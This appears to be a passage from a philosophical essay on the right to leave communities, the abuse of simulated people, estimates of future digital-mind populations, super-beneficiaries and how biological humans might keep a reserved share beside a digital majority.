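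- It prevents islands from invading one another or causing damage such as pollution outside their borders.
- It lets each island decide how much outside media to admit.
- It gives a free ticket out to anyone who asks at one of its embassies.
- It sends a teacher to every child to describe the other islands and explain how to leave.
- It runs a capital that admits anybody.
- It taxes people who use an island's expensive schools for their children and then move away to avoid paying for other people's.

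The rules about media and teachers conflict, because a lesson on other islands is outside information that the parents may not want. Alexander gives priority to the lesson, with good reason, since the children, unlike the adults, didn't choose their island.

Alexander expects the free ticket to improve life even for people who stay, because an employer whose workers can leave has to treat them better. This would protect a blacksmith much more than a villager whom nobody needs. If the elders would be glad to see a troublesome family go, the family can't win better treatment by threatening to leave.

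He has doubts about relying on exit. Americans can easily move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few move for political reasons, because they have homes, friends, families and jobs where they are. He treats the islands as an ideal for comparison, and suggests that subcultures and online groups already provide some of their benefits.

UniGov could become dangerous. Alexander writes that it would burn the city of any community that used the slightest coercion to keep somebody from leaving. He is surely joking, but a government strong enough to protect people from every community could also oppress them all. Nozick's framework has the same weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his minimal state is a monopoly that faces no market competition, and that he mentions no constitutional limits on it.

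### Different gardens, similar walls

In *Utopia's Garden, World, and Wall* (2020), Robin Hanson divides the questions that a utopia raises into three groups. The garden is life inside the community. The world is the larger system of government that the community shares with others. The wall is everything that passes between the community and outsiders, including trade. Hanson thinks outsiders can say little about gardens, because gardens depend on details that only residents understand. He also thinks a small community will have little influence over the world. Walls are a better subject for general advice, because very different communities can use similar ones.

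He pictures a human quarter in a city of strange aliens. The quarter is too small to support itself, so its people have to deal with neighbours they can't fully understand or trust. He recommends dealing with outsiders at arm's length and paying them for results. For example, horse farmers in a space habitat can't judge whether an engineer understands air chemistry, but they can pay her for each week the oxygen stays at a safe level. This doesn't require her to share their religion or them to learn hers.

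The same approach suits the right to leave. Every operator could use the same file format for minds and follow the same procedure for releasing someone. Communities as different as a monastery and a city of gamblers could share these rules without agreeing on anything else. A common procedure would also be easier to check than many different ones, though a flaw in it would affect everyone.

Paying for results works less well when the results are hard to measure. The farmers can measure oxygen, but they can't easily tell whether an outside teacher gave their children a fair account of other places.

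### Strong cultures and open borders

*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) builds on Hanson's essay to sort possible futures after the arrival of advanced AI along two dimensions. The first is how well communities sustain their cultures, by raising children in them and by absorbing newcomers. The second is how easily people and ideas cross the borders between communities.

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
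|---|---|---|
| Strong cultures | Enclosure: distinct communities that nobody can leave | Meta-utopia: distinct communities that people can move between |
| Weak cultures | Collapse: communities lose their identity, and nothing from outside revives them | Takeover: one culture spreads everywhere |

Ramsahoye places a "clash of civilisations" in the middle, where cultures compete for survival and any of the four outcomes could follow.

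A takeover could happen if one country won a race to build advanced AI and imposed its language and values on the rest. It could also happen unintentionally, if AI helped people produce ideas that spread very fast. The remaining possibility is that everybody comes to agree on one good way to live. Ramsahoye counts this as a disaster too, because people would miss out on values that nobody has discovered yet. On Nozick's view, nothing would be wrong with it. The loss seems serious only if people couldn't change their minds later. The problem would then be lock-in, which could happen to a thousand communities as easily as to one.

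Enclosure is the outcome most like the sealed village. The sealed galaxy that kh proposes is an extreme case, which people would enter by choice and from which nobody would ever be rescued. Ramsahoye grants that enclosure would be moderately good if every community were good and everyone already lived in the right one. But those conditions would be unlikely to last once children were born, since some of them would want to live elsewhere.

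Collapse everywhere is the least likely of the four if the communities are independent. If 100 sealed communities each had a 90% chance of eventually losing their culture, the chance that all of them would lose it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. That chance would be far higher if they all depended on the same software or supplier, so separate communities should avoid relying on too many of the same things.

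The meta-utopia is the most attractive outcome, but it may be impossible to sustain. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of Ramsahoye's article, calls this difficulty the symmetry problem. A village that fears outside influence can close its border and filter what its people read, but those measures also trap its members and silence its critics. If the village drops the measures, an aggressive culture may absorb it. He thinks the meta-utopia's stability depends on whether communities can defend themselves selectively, which nobody knows.

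Ramsahoye's measure of openness combines different kinds of traffic, and the problem looks less severe once we separate them. A village can let anyone leave while controlling who and what comes in, as Alexander's islands do. Its young people need some information about other places, but a weekly lesson and access to a library could provide that without unlimited advertising. The Amish show that something like this can work, at least inside a large country that protects them.

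Some rules that protect a group from outsiders also make it harder for members to leave. A ban on selling land to outsiders, for instance, keeps rich newcomers from buying up the village, but it also means that a farmer who wants to leave can sell only to his neighbours, who may offer half as much. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, reports the philosopher Will Kymlicka's argument that a group can protect itself from outsiders without threatening the freedom of its own members, though Halley thinks cultural rights have much deeper problems.

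Ramsahoye wants the law to protect freedom of entry as well as exit, but freedom of entry is harder to accept. If 401 people who liked tractors moved into a village of 400, they could outvote the residents and change its rules. A community that wants to keep a way of life has to be able to refuse people or make them wait before they vote. The article also makes a more worrying remark, that expansionist cultures might need to be excluded from the system, or even face "elimination", if nobody could contain them, although elsewhere it says that the transition should rely on voluntary cooperation. A government allowed to eliminate cultures it considered expansionist would be a bigger threat to most communities than their neighbours were.

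### What makes a right to leave real?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that a free society is a collection of associations that tolerate one another, whether or not they are free internally. A group may be harsh or intolerant towards its members, but its authority lasts only as long as they accept it, so it may not stop them from leaving. He admits that a person who leaves may lose nearly everything, but he doesn't think this makes her unfree to go. He also distrusts the alternative of giving a central government the power to reform every group it dislikes.

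Susan Moller Okin objected in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that a formal right to leave does little for the people who need it most. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and grow up believing that their purpose is to serve a family. A woman with three children, no money and no qualifications is much less able to leave than her husband. She also has less influence at home, because everyone knows leaving would be hard for her. Even if they could leave, Okin thought, women should not have to choose between their rights and the people they love.

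Theorists call people like these women "minorities within minorities". A government that protects a small group from the majority may strengthen those who already hold power inside the group. According to the abstract of Kukathas's *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), what a right of exit amounts to depends on the group a person is leaving, the society she hopes to enter and her own position. Formal permission to leave doesn't address these circumstances, so people also need several kinds of practical support to use the right.

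A resident has to know that other places exist and what they are like. In a simulated valley, the operator could alter a visiting teacher's words before the pupils heard them. Running each child on an outside computer during the lesson would be safest, but parents would have to trust another operator with their children.

She needs a way to travel. In a space habitat, she needs a seat on a ship that somebody else controls, and she may have to wait months. In the valley, she needs a data link, a readable file and the operator's promise to erase whatever remains. A biological villager in a sealed region may need only a gate, but she still has to reach it without her family stopping her.

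If every community may refuse newcomers, a person who is free to leave may have nowhere to go. Alexander's capital solves this, at a cost. Suppose 100,000 digital people live in many small communities, and 1% leave each year with nothing. Giving each leaver a permanent fund of $40,000 for hardware would cost $40 million a year, or $400 per person across all the communities. That seems a fair price for a guarantee that anyone might need.

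She also needs some property. A Hutterite colony in Manitoba, where members owned everything in common, expelled several men who had joined another church. They sued for a share of the colony's assets, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were entitled to nothing. For someone who has worked in a colony since childhood, the threat of leaving with nothing is a strong reason to obey.

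But communities have a reason to keep their property together. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that skilled members were the most likely to leave Israeli kibbutzim, and that common ownership helped keep them there by making it expensive to leave. Neighbours who help a man build his barn expect him to help with theirs, and they might not help him if he could sell the barn and move away the next morning.

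It should be possible to protect someone who leaves without ruining the village. She could take enough to live on, while the village kept the barns and the land. This would be fairly easy in the valley, because the fund that pays for her hardware would be of no use to anyone else after she left. It would also be reasonable to require a short notice period, limited in both outside time and experienced time, so that a departing blacksmith could train a successor.

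Finally, she has to be able to want to go. A ticket out doesn't help a girl whose parents have taught her that everyone outside is unclean. Okin's argument is strongest here, because a person can't use a right that she finds unthinkable. Ramsahoye describes a more extreme version, in which states manufacture members who never wish to leave. Outsiders can require that children meet people from other communities and forbid designers to create minds that are unable to consider leaving, but they can't fix the problem by asking people whether they are happy.

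However, contentment does not prove manipulation. In *Varied Moral World*, a reply to Okin, Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to tell boys at school how they wished to be treated. Many French feminists saw the headscarves only as a symbol of subordination. An inspector in the valley would make the same mistake if he assumed that nobody could really choose to plough with horses.

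### Abuse that nobody outside can see

Suppose the elders of a simulated village have an informal agreement with its operator. A woman criticises them at the meeting of households. That night the operator moves her to an empty copy of the village and runs it at a thousand times normal speed, so by morning she has spent about a year alone. After she returns, she never criticises the elders again. Her neighbours don't know she was gone, so to them she seems to have changed her mind.

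Under a rule of never intervening, outsiders would do nothing even if they found out. The rule has serious arguments in its favor. Rulers have often claimed to be saving people from their own communities. Canadian governments and churches, for example, took about 150,000 Indigenous children from their families and put them in residential schools, where thousands died. Parekh thinks it "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive" to deny minorities group rights until they reform. If outsiders are likely to be cruel or ignorant, keeping them out entirely may be better.

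But a strict rule against intervention can't include a right to leave, because if the elders stop someone from leaving, an outsider has to intervene. The woman in the empty valley can't reach an embassy, and after a year alone she may be too frightened to try. Kukathas's position therefore requires either some outside power to enforce the right or an acceptance that it will sometimes go unenforced. The no-intervention rule makes most sense for places so distant that help would arrive too late.

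Another option is to enforce a short list of protections and leave everything else to each community, including its rules about horses, prayers and who speaks first at the meeting. The list might forbid killing, torture, solitary confinement, editing or resetting people without their consent, and obstructing anyone who wants to leave. This answers much of Parekh's worry, since outsiders wouldn't have to judge whether village life was equal or enlightened enough. The list would clearly forbid the woman's punishment.

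Its weakness is that enforcement begins with a complaint. She may not dare to make one, and a reset could erase her reasons. The central authority could help by moving each adult to an independent computer once a year for a private interview and asking whether she wanted to go back. The elders would learn only who had not returned. If every villager stayed for the same length of time, nobody would attract suspicion by talking longer.

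Even then, the operator could send a copy of the woman saved before her punishment, who would honestly report that nothing had happened. Only tamper-proof records of what the operator had run would reveal the substitution, and somebody would have to examine them.

Regular inspections can uncover abuse without examining everyone. Suppose the elders punish five of the 1,000 villagers each year, and inspectors examine the complete records of 100 villagers chosen at random. The inspectors have about a 41% chance of finding at least one victim in the first year, and about a 93% chance within five years if the elders choose their victims independently each time. Examining everyone would find all the victims, but it would also expose the private lives of 995 people who had not been punished. If inspectors announced their visits, they would mostly see good behavior put on for the inspection.

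The best rule for a simulated village seems to be a short list of forbidden acts, private interviews for everyone, and random checks that look only for those acts. Without the list, inspectors could treat any unfamiliar custom as abuse. Inspection is still needed to find the most carefully hidden crimes. A village in a sealed region of a planet needs less inspection, since an operator can't reset its people and a prisoner has at least some chance of escaping.

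The authority also has to decide what to do when it finds the woman's lost year. Burning the city would kill her along with the elders. It could instead offer to fund every villager's move, put the elders on trial and transfer the valley to another operator. Anyone who wants to stay would keep the farms and feast days.

The authority should also examine its own conduct. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that scholars have seen too few options for protecting women and girls in minority groups because they have overlooked the state's part in making them vulnerable. The authority may have paid the village's money to the elders, or accepted their word for what the villagers wanted. Paying each villager directly and hearing from each one privately would weaken the elders without anyone having to enter the valley.

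## Could biological people keep a place beside a digital majority?

Suppose half the people in a village upload and the other half stay on Earth with their horses. Even if nobody oppresses those who stay, most of their neighbours might eventually be digital people, who could have other uses for the land.

### How large could a digital population grow?

Writers who expect a digital majority mostly base this on how fast digital people could be copied. If 1,000 digital people doubled their number every year, they would pass eight billion in 23 years. Even very fast-growing biological populations have taken nearly two decades to double.

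Digital people might also need much less land. A horse farmer needs about two hectares. Solar panels on two hectares of sunny land would produce around 200 kilowatts on average, enough to run 1,000 digital people if each drew 200 watts. If memory were no obstacle, today's best chips would need roughly 200 watts to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, the researcher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 best guess for a human brain.

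Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, makes two separate estimates of how many digital minds people will want to make in the years up to 2050. He counts AI systems that show enough of five outward traits: steady goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence.

For one, he lists possible uses, such as virtual friends, tutors, robot pets, office workers and copies of the dead. He guesses when each product will become good enough to sell, how many customers it could have and how many of them will adopt it, and adds up the results. For the other, he starts from the world's AI chips. The number of minds that could run at once is

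*C* × *f* ÷ *b*

where *C* is the total computing power of those chips, *f* is the fraction that people devote to digital minds, and *b* is what one mind needs. The last column of the table assumes moderate growth in chips, a fraction of 0.01%, and minds the size of a small language model from 2023.

| Year | By uses, median | By uses, mean | By uses, high | By chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million |
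| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion | 532 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few unlikely scenarios, such as one in which companies replace most office workers with humanlike AI, involve enormous numbers of digital people. By the median estimate, biological people would still be a large majority in 2050.

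Few of these minds would resemble the villagers in the valley. Shiller expects virtual friends, assistants and game characters to be the most common, and copies of the dead to remain rare. He assumes that a virtual friend runs for only six hours a week, so out of a billion such friends, about 36 million would be running at any moment. If each mind needed as much computing as a whole human brain, the chip estimate for 2050 would fall from 2.3 billion to about 3 million.

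Shiller does not try to say which of these systems would be conscious or have moral status. He also leaves out minds that people create but never use, and independent AIs that copy themselves, which he notes could become very numerous. Self-copying is what would produce a digital majority, so his figures are little evidence against one later. The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* gave a median probability of 50% that somebody will create a conscious digital mind by 2050, and 65% by 2100.

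### What is a super-beneficiary?

Digital people could have large claims on resources even if there were few of them. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses super-beneficiaries, beings that get much more well-being than a human does from the same resources. In 1974 Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. He meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could make such beings, and they describe nine ways a digital mind might gain more than a human. Several of the doubts in the table come from Mathers's reply, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*.

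| Advantage | How it would work | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fast copying | Numbers grow until hardware runs out | Large numbers don't make anyone more efficient |
| Cheap living | Needs no food, housing or medicine | Nobody has shown how cheap it would be |
| Speed | Many experienced years in one calendar year | Faster running costs more |
| More frequent pleasure | Designers remove boredom and most pain | A mind that never tires of one pleasure may do nothing else |
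| More intense pleasure | Bliss that no human brain can reach | Intensity is hard to compare between minds |
| Easy desires | Wants only that somebody press a red button once | Some theories don't count pointless desires |
| Strong desires | Cares more than any human could | There is no agreed scale for comparing desires |
| Excellence | More knowledge, virtue and friendship | Pursuing one good may crowd out the others |
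| Size | A larger or smaller mind gives more welfare for its cost | Nobody knows how welfare changes with size |

The argument for more intense pleasure comes from evolution. An animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few seconds, but no meal or mating gains it nearly as much as quickly. Evolution would therefore have favored making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and a designer need not copy that imbalance. The argument about size is that human brains are unlikely to be, by chance, the most efficient size for producing welfare. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind uses, many tiny minds would produce the most welfare from the same resources, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones would.

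An emulated villager would have the first three advantages but few of the others, because she would still have a human mind. The largest claims would come from minds designed from scratch.

Mathers objects that fast copying doesn't belong on the list. A super-beneficiary is an individual who turns resources into well-being efficiently, and a million digital people could each be no more efficient than a human. Their total welfare would be large, but they would also use a large amount of resources.

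What humans owe digital people depends on whether digital people are merely numerous or include super-beneficiaries. If they are merely numerous, equal shares would satisfy their claims, and a limit on copying could keep those shares from shrinking. But even one super-beneficiary could have a claim to far more than an equal share, and limiting copying would not reduce that claim.

### Why both obvious responses could be disastrous

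People could treat digital minds as equipment and ignore their claims. But if these minds can feel more than humans can, they may also be able to suffer more, and there could be billions of them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that earlier defences of special privilege for one group served to justify racial oppression and the abuse of animals. A gentler defence is that people may favour members of their own community over strangers, as states do when they spend more on their own citizens. But a digital assistant who has worked in the village for twenty years belongs to the community more than a human on another continent.

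Fully honouring digital people's claims could end humanity. A simple utilitarian would have to give all resources to the super-beneficiaries and let humans die out once they were no longer useful. Rejecting utilitarianism would not remove the danger, since equal votes and equal incomes for beings who can copy themselves would soon leave biological people without power or money. Suppose the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital people for a year. An office that used its budget to buy as much life as possible would fund the digital people first.

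Mathers replies that treating people equally does not require paying everyone the same. Many countries give disabled people extra benefits because they need more, and few people find this unjust. Humans could likewise receive more than digital people. This answers the worry about equal payments, but a budget can still run out. Britain's health service refuses to fund some drugs because the same money would give other patients many more years of healthy life.

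### Three ways to divide everything

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. The last two columns judge each by the best that could happen from that point of view.

| Policy | Humans get | Super-beneficiaries get | Value to a total utilitarian | Value to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Very low | 100% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 100% | None |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% | Perhaps 90% or more |

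They prefer policy C because it does very well on both standards. It protects against the chance that either moral view is mistaken, and each side has reason to accept it as a bargain. They add that any such agreement should include strong measures against creating minds with terrible lives.

Mathers notes that they don't explain the figure of 90%. It presumably reflects the fact that extra resources matter less to people who are already rich. To test it, suppose every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount to human welfare, counting from today's level. If total resources were *R* times what humans use now, humans would gain log₁₀ *R* steps by taking everything and four fewer by taking 0.01%. Policy C would then be worth

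1 − 4 ÷ log₁₀ *R*

of the best humans could have. The Sun gives off about 2 × 10¹³ times as much power as people now use. If *R* were that large, policy C would be worth about 70%. With the light of four billion galaxies, *R* would be about 10³³ and policy C would be worth about 88%. So 90% is plausible only if the future is extremely large or human welfare has a ceiling. Mathers also points out that Bostrom had earlier suggested that people might discover expensive new ways to live extremely well.

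The policy would be lethal if applied to the Earth today, because 0.01% of the land would give each person less than two square metres. Humans would need to keep most of the Earth at first, and their share of all resources could fall safely only as total resources grew.

Utilitarians may also think policy C gives up more than it seems to. If there are four billion reachable galaxies, 0.01% of them is 400,000 galaxies, and a utilitarian will think of all the happy lives those could have supported.

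### Displacement without a conquest

Lucius Caviola, one of the two researchers behind the expert survey, describes how biological people might lose their place through their own generous decisions. He distinguishes digital minds that are content to serve from those that want to run their own lives.

1. People make minds that want freedom. Some want companions whose affection seems authentic, while others want to upload themselves, have digital children or bring back dead relatives. Some may think it wrong to create willing servants.
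2. People come to see these minds as beings with moral status and give them rights to earn, own property and vote. A court ruling could do the same before any legislature had considered the consequences.
3. The minds copy themselves, work faster than humans and come to hold most of the wealth and votes.
4. They then have to decide how much to spend on biological people.

Biological people could lose their place even if nobody seizes power and digital people have exactly our values. Caviola asks what we would do about a group of humans who could live well only if we spent a trillion dollars on them. We would help up to a point, but might eventually let the group die out humanely. Digital people might reach the same conclusion about us.

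Caviola is very unsure how likely this is. The public may foresee the danger and refuse to grant such rights. Respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* expected only limited public support for full civil rights within ten years of the first digital mind. Cheap copying could also keep digital workers' wages close to the cost of their hardware, so few of them would become rich.

The comparison with the trillion-dollar group works only if supporting humans would take a large share of what the digital people own. If the digital people controlled many stars, feeding everyone on Earth would take almost none of their resources, but keeping them interested in doing it would be harder.

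A villager's uploaded sister would surely help him, but if her community ran at 260 times normal speed, it would live through 26,000 years in one outside century. Its members might then feel about as close to him as we do to the people of the last ice age.

### Why should biological people get a reserved share?

The villagers who stayed might say that the land is theirs because they bought or inherited it before digital people arrived. A utilitarian will answer that property rights are useful because they encourage people to look after things and discourage fighting, but that they should give way when they prevent far more good than they protect. Governments already force owners to sell land for railways. Even Nozick, who defended strong property rights, denied that anyone could claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he liked for water. Prior ownership may also protect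 a farm, but it gives humans no claim to distant galaxies, which they don't already own.

Humans might also ask digital people to promise them a permanent reserve before granting them rights. Utilitarians value promises because trust is useful, so they would have a fairly good reason to keep this one. Digital people will also differ from one another in wealth and speed, so any group falling behind would have cause to worry if the majority broke its promise to humans. The reason to keep the promise is weaker if the majority can break it secretly or no longer needs anyone's trust. Digital people created later also wouldn't have made the promise. Shulman and Bostrom consider designing new minds to support the reserve, and think this may be acceptable if the preference is mild and leaves those minds free to get on with their lives.

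Others would keep biological people for the sake of variety, as we protect rare species. To a utilitarian, variety matters only when it makes somebody's life better, and digital people could produce plenty of it. The argument would also protect very few humans, since one village of 1,000 might satisfy anybody who wanted an example of horse farming. G. A. Cohen's case for valuing particular things, such as the village's churchyard, gives more support to the humans who already exist. A utilitarian would count only the grief that losing them would cause.

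In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) looks for a reason against replacing humanity that depends only on welfare. He imagines replacing one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times her well-being. Total and average welfare both rise. Prioritarians, who give more weight to benefits for people who are badly off, must also call this an improvement. Repeating the replacement eventually leaves no humans. Someone could deny that the replacement is an improvement by holding that an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody, but that view doesn't imply that replacing humanity would make the world worse.

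Hong's solution is to give extra weight to groups that are badly off. In his simplest version, the value of an outcome is

√(total human welfare) + √(total super-beneficiary welfare)

With a square root, each extra unit of welfare counts for less the more welfare a group already has. If super-beneficiaries are *k* times as efficient as humans, the best share for humans is 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). A logarithm flattens faster than a square root and gives a very different share.

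| How a group's welfare counts | Humans' share if *k* is 1,000 | Humans' share if *k* is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 0% | 0% |
| Square root | About 0.1% | About 0.01% |
| Logarithm | 50% | 50% |

The square root with *k* at 10,000 gives exactly the division that Shulman and Bostrom propose. But the theory doesn't determine which curve is right, so it supports a reserve without specifying how large it should be.

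The theory also depends on what counts as a group. If each individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it favours replacement again. Hong suggests choosing groups by features that explain large differences in well-being, and checking the choice against our judgements about who should get what. This leaves much open. If digital people split into 1,000 recognised peoples, each group would get an equal share under the logarithm, and the humans' share would fall from half to about 0.1%.

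Hong admits that his view can have ugly results. It might favour adding one adequate life to a tiny group of royals over doubling the welfare of a vast group whose lives are barely worth living. A utilitarian would say this shows the mistake of giving weight to groups, which don't feel anything. A digital person who loses a large benefit so that a human can have a small one may fairly ask why belonging to her group should count against her.

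None of these arguments would persuade a strict utilitarian to give up a large share. They are more persuasive to someone unsure which moral view is right, because setting aside a small reserve would sacrifice little according to one view and prevent a catastrophe according to several others.

### Keeping a reserve for ten thousand years

To have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, a reserve could have only about a 1 in 95,000 chance of failing each year. This would be harder to achieve beside digital people who run much faster than biological people. If a digital parliament running at 260 times normal speed reviewed the treaty protecting the reserve every 25 years of its own time, it would hold about 1,040 reviews in a calendar century. Even if each review had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the treaty, the treaty would have about a 35% chance of surviving the century.

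Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and who design their successors to want the same. This is a form of lock-in, so the founders might preserve a bad treaty. It would be safer if the digital people also had ordinary reasons to respect the reserve. They might see biological people as their ancestors, or support a general rule against taking from the weak because they might one day be weak themselves.

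Distance would help too. Caviola suggests that biological people might govern Earth while digital people govern the rest of the reachable universe. Digital people could visit or work on Earth but not vote there. They need power and cooling but not farmland or breathable air, so they may have little reason to want Earth once they can build elsewhere.

Until then, the villagers could lose their land without anyone breaking the treaty. The two hectares that feed one farmer could run 1,000 digital people. If each paid $20 a year towards the site, it would bring in $20,000, probably more than the farmer earns from barley. Some villagers might sell to pay debts or because their children have left. A property tax based on the land's market value would push out the rest. A lasting reserve therefore needs limits on taxes and on sales to outsiders. It also needs its own food, power and medicine, since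 neighbours who supplied these could end the reserve by stopping deliveries.

### Protected or self-governing?

A digital government could keep the villagers safe and still control their lives. It might supply doctors, turn away developers, and forbid tractors because visitors enjoy watching the horses. The villagers would then be protected but not self-governing. To govern themselves, they would need the power to decide whether to use tractors and admit visitors, and some way to make the neighbours obey the treaty.

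The history of Indigenous reservations in the United States shows how much this difference can matter. In 1868 the government promised the Sioux the Black Hills by treaty. After an army expedition found gold there, Congress took the hills in 1877. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed the Sioux compensation, but they have refused the money because they want the land. Starting in 1887, Congress divided much of the reservations' common land into private plots and opened what it called the surplus to settlers. Native nations' land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934.

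Officials often described their control as protection. The government held land and money in trust for Native people, and in 2009 it agreed to a $3.4 billion settlement over claims that it had mismanaged them. Since 1975, Native nations have been able to take over many federal programmes on their reservations. Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves found in 1994 that forestry became more productive as tribes took over more of the work from federal employees. Self-government has not ended poverty on reservations, and Congress still claims the power to override treaties. But old promises can still have some legal force. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the Creek Nation's nineteenth-century reservation still existed for purposes of criminal law, because Congress had never abolished it.

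The comparison with Indigenous reservations has limits. Settlers invaded lands where Indigenous nations already lived, and governments forced many of those nations onto reservations by war and hunger. Biological people would instead be creating their future neighbours, and would hold nearly all the power when negotiating the first terms. Early digital people would therefore be the ones at risk of having others decide everything for them. Settlers also wanted the farmland and water that Indigenous people used, whereas digital people might come to want different things. Reservations are home to living nations that change their own laws and customs, and people on a human reserve should be free to do the same.

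Villagers who governed themselves might mistreat a minority or vote to sell land their grandchildren would need. Requiring two votes, a generation apart, before land could pass to outsiders would prevent a hasty sale without giving the neighbours control. Anyone who wanted to leave could take money instead of land.

A treaty that reserved the Earth for "humanity" would have to specify who represents humanity. Existing states would probably negotiate it, and some of them hold land that Indigenous nations still claim. Unless those nations took part in their own right, the treaty could confirm the loss of their land while promising to protect everyone else's.
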